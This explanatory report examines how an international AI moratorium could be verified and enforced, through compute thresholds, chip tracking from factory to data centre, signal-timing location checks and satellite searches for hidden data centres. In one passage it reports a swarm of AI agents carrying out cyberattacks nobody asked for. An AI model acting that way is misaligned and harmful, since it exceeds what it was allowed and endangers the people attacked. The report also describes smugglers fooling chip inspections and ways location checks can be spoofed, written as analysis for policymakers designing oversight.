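# Enforcing an international AI moratorium: verification, monitoring by narrow AI, and the reach of international law

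## What a moratorium would forbid and what enforcing it involves

An international AI moratorium is an agreement between states to halt specified kinds of AI development, either temporarily or permanently. No such agreement is in force. Since 2025, several groups have drafted designs, mainly out of concern about superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The designs differ in what they forbid and for how long, but under any of them, a government that stops its own companies while a rival continues gives up an advantage and gains very little in return.

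Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its obligations. It relies on monitoring, the continuing collection of data. Enforcement covers the measures that prevent, stop or penalise a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) observes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell who is complying. If verification methods are weak, negotiations may never start.

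### How advanced AI is built, and where a rule can bite

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Developers train the model by running it over enormous quantities of data while an automated procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months. Afterwards, the developer usually trains the model further on narrower material (post-training). Using the finished model is called inference, and it runs on the same kinds of chip as training, which complicates an inspector's work.

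AI progress comes from research ideas as well as more chips, because a better algorithm achieves the same capability with less computing power.

A treaty could in principle restrict any of these things, but most proposals begin with compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the choke points: the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Model weights and algorithms have no such bottleneck, because anyone who holds a copy can make another.

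Another advantage of limiting training hardware is that the limits apply before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a halt has to come at this stage. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require much more invasive measures.

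Compute is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce such capabilities, and that the scale needed falls every year as algorithms improve. They propose a limit anyway, set low to allow for the uncertainty.

The unit for such limits is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training runs are measured in total FLOP and chips in FLOP per second. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Chips spend part of a real run waiting for data, so assuming 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A thousand H100s then perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Sixteen H100s need about five years for the same run. Because newer chips are faster,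 the proposals count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever the hardware.

### The thresholds

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an activity is banned, licensed or monitored. The strictest thresholds come from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours halting the race to superintelligence. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need approval and must accept monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs face no requirements. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would cover a modest university cluster but not a gaming computer.

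By the arithmetic above, an unmonitored cluster of exactly 16 H100s could cross the 10²² threshold in about 18 days, so the cluster rule does not stop small unapproved runs. But the rule does limit larger ones, because the owner of a single unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach the banned scale.

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds of three other proposals, all from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column below uses the same 40% assumption for each.

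| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | 10,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000,000 |

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second respectively. If those caps refer to peak speed, they correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Hardware at the lower cap would need nearly eight years to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so in *A Narrow Path* the speed cap would limit training runs well before the cap on total compute did.

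The threshold in the loosest ban is a thousand times higher than in the strictest. A million H100s, or even a hundred thousand running for most of a year, require a very large industrial site, while a thousand fit in an ordinary building. The lower threshold gives more protection against a dangerous model but is much harder to enforce.

The MIRI agreement would also ban training runs as large as some that companies have already completed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models under the agreement.

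### Two designs in full

Besides setting the thresholds, the MIRI agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition and be the first members of an Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. Members would locate existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. They would begin by determining whether a given set of chips is running existing models or training new ones.

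Better algorithms could improve AI capabilities without more hardware, so the agreement also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea but think it necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. They would still allow narrow, application-specific systems such as self-driving cars. Members would use export controls on chips and chip-making equipment against countries outside the coalition, then sanctions, and, as a last resort, measures to disrupt a project.

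The draft acknowledges that it would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. Its backers consider it technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but they say the political will does not exist.

The second design, *AI 2040: Plan A*, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown".

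Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, sets out the mechanism. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones, which the plan's designers think they could do for 98.5% of them. All those chips then go into data centres that each side may audit. Development continues under a ceiling on AI capabilities, which the two governments raise together, at the same rate, until the mid-2030s. They then pause at systems about as able as the best human experts. Those systems, under heavy guard, help work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

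Alexander's account also gives three reasons for the plan's time limit. Arms control deals tend to collapse. A cheater might be able to reach a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5% of chips after somewhat more than a decade. Improving chips and algorithms would also eventually make dangerous training possible on ordinary academic hardware. A halt with no programme for using the time faces all three problems.

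Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, according to the summary of an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). There would be no world regulator. The initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to the same summary, and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These are the planners' own estimates, and nobody has yet deployed the equipment at scale. The planners give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

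The two designs differ most on research. MIRI's agreement would prohibit some research, while Plan A would have AI companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, on the theory that openness improves safety work and makes cheating easier to detect.

### A ban, a halt and a slower pace

Neither of these designs is a permanent ban, in the sense of a prohibition with no end date and no condition for release. The MIRI agreement would halt development until safety is shown, which Scher and colleagues expect could last decades. They suggest lifting the halt after alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has built up a record of solved problems over years, experts agree that the methods work, and controls on misuse are in place. Plan A slows development first and halts it later, and Kokotajlo says the pause may continue indefinitely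 if alignment remains unsolved. The AI Futures Project also sketched a longer stop, called Plan S. In the discussion beneath the project's announcement, one of the plan's creators described it as a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

Checking compliance in a given year is much the same under a permanent ban as under an indefinite halt, but a permanent ban is harder to sustain over time. It has to remain in force even though governments can withdraw, and remain enforceable as technical improvements reduce the hardware a violator needs. It also gives reluctant states no prospect of being allowed to resume development if they wait.

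The case for halting rests on alignment being hard and failure being irreversible. Scher and colleagues point out that developers cannot read a model's goals from its weights or adjust the weights to give it particular goals, and that they still fail at easier problems, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They add that no method reliably predicts when a dangerous capability will appear, so a plan to stop at the last safe moment could stop too late. They also doubt the counterargument that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, since early systems capable of that research might not be trustworthy enough to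 do it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known opponent of a halt among those who accept the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Two developments prompted this: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Under pacing, training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if used well.

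In the November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. It goes further on method than the first essay, outlining legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build better AI systems.

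Those reasons concern whether a pause is desirable more than whether it is feasible. The first is also much weaker if the agreement demonstrably stops China too. Scher and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, make a similar calculation. An American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and an American-Chinese pause without wider enforcement perhaps a couple of years. Both sides therefore need to know whether a rival's compliance can be checked. Amodei's own plan ends in coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and he acknowledges that verifying it would be a challenge.

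Slowing AI development may be harder to verify than halting it. Under a halt, any large new training run is a violation, so an inspector only has to establish that one is taking place. Under a speed limit on development or a ceiling that rises over time, the inspector must also judge how capable the resulting model is, or how much of the work AI did.

### The politics in late 2026

Support within the industry for having the option to slow down has grown quickly. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. By September it had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026)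 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the same message. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the world lacks these tools today, and it does not commit anyone to using them.

The US government has so far responded with self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI, since President Trump ordered the federal government that same day to use the new term instead. The one-page accord calls for the companies to place four tiers of checks on themselves, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It leaves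 companies free to continue development.

The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, now have a channel for discussing AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in late September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a line of communication for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which likens the line to a nuclear hotline, quotes both governments' wording, and neither passage contains any limit on development. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue had begun. A hotline lets each side explain an accident to the other, but it doesn't give either side the right to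 inspect the other's data centres, which every design above requires.

### Five tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the work most clearly. They derive three tasks from the principle that wherever there is enough capacity to break the agreement, that capacity must be under control.

Enforcing a moratorium requires bringing new chips under control as they leave the factory, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and preventing chips already in monitored facilities from doing forbidden work.

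If the control of new chips succeeds completely, states need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement takes effect, because no new ones can be diverted afterwards. Two of the three tasks have a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a declared data centre is computing, its operator can cut the power, and if chips go missing between factory and customer, governments can halt production at a handful of plants. The search for hidden capacity has no such fallback, because nobody can switch off a data centre without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first as the threshold drops. In their review of eight proposals, it and the control of new chips received less attention than the policing of declared sites.

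Their analysis is deliberately technical and ends at detection. They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, but warn that these may become obstacles before the technical limits do. Making a moratorium work requires two more tasks.

Enforcing a moratorium requires legal authority over private companies, because treaties are made between states but companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers. Someone must have the right to enter buildings, seal machines, question staff and punish owners, and the other parties to the treaty must be able to see that these powers are used. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check the other's domestic enforcement.

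Enforcement also involves responding to violations. Scher and colleagues note that methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones, in which a state expels the inspectors and starts training. Breakout time then matters most: the time a violator needs to reach the prohibited capability after it starts cheating. The MIRI agreement lets existing chips survive so that people can keep using today's AI, and its drafters accept that breakout could be quick as a result. If the world instead dismantled its chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Kokotajlo proposes that if the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built since it was signed.

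## Tracking AI chips from factory to data centre

Following an AI chip from the factory is much easier than finding it once it has disappeared. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips, but there are tens of thousands of data centres, and from a distance an AI chip looks much like other computer hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore recommend building verification mainly around the chips, with the search for secret data centres as a supplement.

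Article VI of the MIRI draft would require inspectors to monitor every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared data centre, meaning one that a party has reported and opened to monitoring. Any plant where tracking is not feasible would have to stop making AI chips until the agreement's technical body approved its arrangements. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written, but existing export controls give a fair idea of what the records would contain.

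### From lithography machine to finished chip

Tracking would start with ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, with an inspector recording who buys each one and where it goes. Article VI presumes approval for chip sales between parties but requires the consent of the whole Executive Council for transfers of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that the equipment rule is stricter because chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a country that joined the agreement, built chip plants and then withdrew could supply itself for many. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret chip plant infeasible today because making frontier chips requires such a large and complex facility.

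TSMC then prints the logic chips, many at a time, on silicon discs called wafers. It makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants run the process behind most AI chips. An inspector would compare the wafers going in with the chips that pass testing and the rejects the plant destroys, because the simplest way to steal chips at this stage is to record good ones as defective. A plant can also make chips for a customer who should not have them. In June 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

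SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that every current leading AI chip needs. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to logic. Inspectors can compare memory deliveries with the number of chips that packaging plants report. If the three memory firms ship enough for a million chips and the plants report 900,000, inspectors need an explanation for the difference.

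A finished chip can have two identifiers, a printed serial number and a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer builds into the hardware. A central registry would record both for every chip, along with its owner and location.

Arms control offers a partial precedent for monitoring factories. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at a factory's gates could weigh vehicles leaving it and sometimes x-ray them. Chips are harder to police this way because they are small and it is hard to tell what they do by looking at them. Scher and colleagues propose banning all production of new AI chips if tracking proves unworkable, though this would also forgo the useful work those chips could have done. Even with working controls, the Executive Council could cap annual production to prevent any party from building a stockpile that would shorten its breakout time.

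### From the factory gate to the data centre

After packaging, the number of companies involved grows quickly. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, and others from a large network of small resellers supplied by a few big distributors (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

No central registry of AI chips is known to exist. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, create one. Even without a registry, an auditor can check a sample of chips by comparing their export licences, invoices, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts. But smugglers can forge documents, and under American law Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller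 intends to divert the chips.

Shipments are a weak point because a chip in a crate cannot transmit its location. Reuters reported in 2025 that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted to China. Such trackers may catch a particular smuggler, but they are more a police tactic than a way to account for millions of chips.

When the chip arrives, an inspector checks its serial number against the registry. Labels are easy to copy, so a stronger check is to power up the chip and test whether it holds the right key. Any later sale needs a new registry entry. Under the MIRI draft, parties need only make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, because its drafters expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued all the clusters.

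The last entry in the registry records the chip's destruction. An operator could falsely report that working chips had failed and then sell them, so inspectors would need to see the remains and know how many failures to expect. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips should report around 450 failures a year and would have to explain several thousand.

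### What smuggling shows

American controls on selling advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022, are the closest thing to a full-scale trial of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

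Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, reached this figure partly by adding up public allegations. These total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI scaled up by assuming that journalists and prosecutors had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade. It also estimated the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, though both results rest heavily on guesses about undetected trade. A ChinaTalk analyst's estimate was lower, at 452,000, but it is not an independent check because it built on the same earlier CNAS work that shaped Epoch AI's dealer model.

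Two cases make up most of the alleged total. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The scheme allegedly sent $2.5 billion worth to a front company, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China.

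The Super Micro case also shows how an inspection can fail. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the smugglers replaced servers already sent to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites an earlier press investigation, which similarly found that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of departed servers onto other machines.

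Under today's export controls, smugglers need to evade the authorities only until the chips reach China, where selling them is legal. If China joined a moratorium, Chinese police would be looking for the chips too. This would help against private smugglers, but not if the Chinese government, or any other, wants the hidden chips for itself.

### Locating a chip by signal timing

Once a chip is running, inspectors can check roughly where it is without visiting. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

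No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to roughly 1,000 km. Cables also take detours and the chip needs time to sign, so the true distance is usually shorter.

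For a landmark in Singapore, even the 1,500 km limit rules out mainland China. Ruling it out is harder from Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply in well under a millisecond, so the method requires many landmarks near places where smuggling is likely.

The test can show that a chip is near a landmark but never that it is far away, because an owner can always delay a reply. The rule therefore has to put the burden of proof on the owner and require an inspection when a reply is late or missing.

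A smuggler gains little by placing a relay device next to the landmark to answer on behalf of a chip in another country. Without the chip's key, the device must forward the random number to the chip and wait for its reply, so the response time still includes the journey there and back. A fast private line helps the smuggler only if inspectors have assumed ordinary internet speeds. If they take 10 milliseconds to mean 500 km, for example, a chip connected by direct fibre could be up to 1,000 km away. Using the speed of light as the limit closes this gap but enlarges the circle around each landmark in which the chip could be.

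A stolen key defeats the test, because any device near the landmark can then sign and reply in time while the real chip runs anywhere in the world. Scher and Thiergart consider key theft the main security problem. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but they think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. They estimate that better chips would take at least two years to develop. A separate secure processor, sealed with the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, could be ready sooner. It would take one or two years to develop, and about another year to produce and fit to existing chips. An attacker who takes over a landmark server can also falsify the measurements.

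The cost of location verification is too small, relative to the price of the chips, to be an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the same underlying study for a total below $1 million over several years. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification on exported advanced chips.

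### Comparing the methods

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that nobody yet uses to verify export controls but that they think the United States could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal timing | Novel | High | Not invasive |
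| Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Stricter checks on customers' identity | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those identity checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of the compute that cloud companies sell | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |
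| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. The high rating for signal timing looks generous for a treaty, where the suspect may be a government that has physical access to the chips and controls the network. Unlike the table, Ansari distinguishes software-based timing, which is a near-term prospect, from versions with strong tamper resistance, which still require research and development.

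In a random return request, an inspector picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip back from another country. If an owner has lost 1% of its chips, 300 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. But if 1,000 chips are missing from a worldwide registry of 20 million, the same chance requires about 60,000 requests. The method is therefore better suited to exposing an owner who has sold a substantial share of a site's chips than to finding a small theft from a very large stock.

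Avellar and Grunewald recommend signal timing as the routine check, video as corroboration, and visits for the riskiest exports or when something looks wrong.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many chips a violator might already have hidden. They begin with 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese buyers hold 1.12 million and other buyers hold 3.36 million. They expect investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

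These figures are in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of 20 million. The number of physical chips is different. For example, CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 852,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Keeping a registry requires the number of physical chips, while applying the treaty limits requires their computing capacity.

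Epoch AI traces chips mainly through sales revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' estimates, which indicate who bought the chips but not where they are. It has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Most of the untraced chips are probably not hidden, since they belong largely to smaller cloud companies that Epoch AI has not itemised.

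The estimate of a million is therefore little more than an order-of-magnitude figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until April 2026 a data error had inflated the "Other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire estimated remainder. Smuggled chips alone could account for most of the million or exceed it. Delivery times add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that, assuming a three-month lag, only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. On the day an agreement took effect, a fifth of the world's capacity could be in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation.

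These numbers make some of the proposals look optimistic. Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% of the end-2025 stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling into China alone. To reach 98.5%, the governments would have to find most of the smuggled chips as well as nearly all the others. MIRI's threshold is even more demanding, because a thousand H100s, about 0.005% of the stock, can reach it in a month.

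The stock has also grown since. *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* (Emberson) reports that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that pace, the total would be about 66 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

### Chips that tracking would miss

Chips sold before the agreement are the largest gap in tracking, since no inspector followed them from the factory. Governments would have to rely on compulsory declarations, sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, and then search for undeclared sites. Rapid growth in chip production would help at first, because tracked chips would soon outnumber the old ones. A cap on production, which Article VI allows, would slow the fall in the old chips' share of the total.

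Old chips also remain dangerous for years. According to the American think tank IFP, earlier generations have been used to train frontier models for roughly four years. Companies retire them mainly because better ones arrive, which would matter less under a halt. If its chips failed as rarely as those at the supercomputing centre, a hidden cluster could outlast a temporary moratorium of five or ten years. Under a permanent ban, the chips would eventually wear out, and the cluster's operators could not replace them as long as the controls on new production held.

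Consumer graphics cards are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. The MIRI draft covers them in principle, because its limit on unmonitored clusters depends on total capacity or memory and applies to any hardware that people can repurpose for AI. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, which 54 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed. But inspectors who count memory deliveries and watch advanced packaging would miss gaming cards, because these generally do not use high-bandwidth memory and people buy them in ordinary shops.

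China's own chip industry lies outside the supply chain that makes tracking attractive. By April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest supplier of AI computing power, judging by the chips' rated speeds. Huawei's volumes are still small: Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 132,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025, against 2.96 million for Nvidia. But one such quarter would supply 132 clusters capable of reaching MIRI's limit in a month. Western governments can put inspectors into TSMC's plants and withhold ASML's machines, but only the Chinese government can let inspectors into Chinese plants. If it refused, the other parties would have to estimate Huawei's output from outside.

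## Finding data centres that were not declared

Chips missing from the records still need electricity, cooling, a building and maintenance staff to run, and investigators can look for each of these. Their chances of finding a site depend mainly on its size. Hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place would be a major engineering project, while 100 fit in a shipping container.

### What gives a data centre away

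Almost all the electricity chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is the most distinctive part of a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how this equipment looks from above. Cooling towers are large blocks topped with rows of round fans, which a trained analyst can identify when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Air-cooled chillers, a smaller kind of refrigeration unit, have fans that usually show clearly only when each pixel covers less than 30 centimetres. Analysts also look for electrical substations and for rows of backup generators beside a big, flat-roofed hall. But some Amazon data centres may show no clear cooling equipment, and in hot countries the substation may be indoors.

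Satellites are the core of what arms controllers call national technical means: a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it can use without the other party's permission or cooperation. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures from better angles, but they need access to the airspace, which a government with a secret site would refuse. Thermal satellites might detect a data centre's waste heat directly. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has 3.5-metre pixels, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves testing it on data centres to future research.

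Electricity records can also help reveal undeclared data centres. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night, but a data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, and the utility's records don't show power that an owner generates on site.

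Koopmanschap and Barten expect less from signals intelligence. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. This produces distinctive traffic, but it stays on the site's internal network, which the owner can disconnect from the internet. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even underground, but they have to be close to the site. They are therefore better for checking suspected sites than for finding new ones.

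Undeclared data centres are often easiest to find during construction. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and its foundations and steel frame are visible from above for much of that time. Analysts can use archived images to look for earlier construction at sites finished before an agreement took effect.

### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten examined four sizes of facility. The table gives their power and cooling figures for each size, and how long a facility of that size would take to reach the limits set by the strictest and loosest training bans, assuming 40% utilisation as before.

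| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9.5 months | 790 years |

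A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square metres of floor, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a building this small looks unusual. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

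Investigators must rule out more innocent sites when they search for smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it misses many Chinese sites. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Many other businesses draw 0.1 MW around the clock, so investigators cannot identify a data centre of that size from electricity records alone.

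Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The only upper limit they give is a rough figure of one million unaccounted-for chips.

The 10,000 figure rests on one open study, Joshua Clymer's test of an image classifier. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may also do better than published research.

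The limit is one of power and cooling, so the number of chips it corresponds to is uncertain. A separate study of underwater data centres estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW, including servers and networking. At that rate, 10 MW supports only about 6,700 H100s. But newer chips do more computing per watt, so a violator can fit more computing capacity under the same limit.

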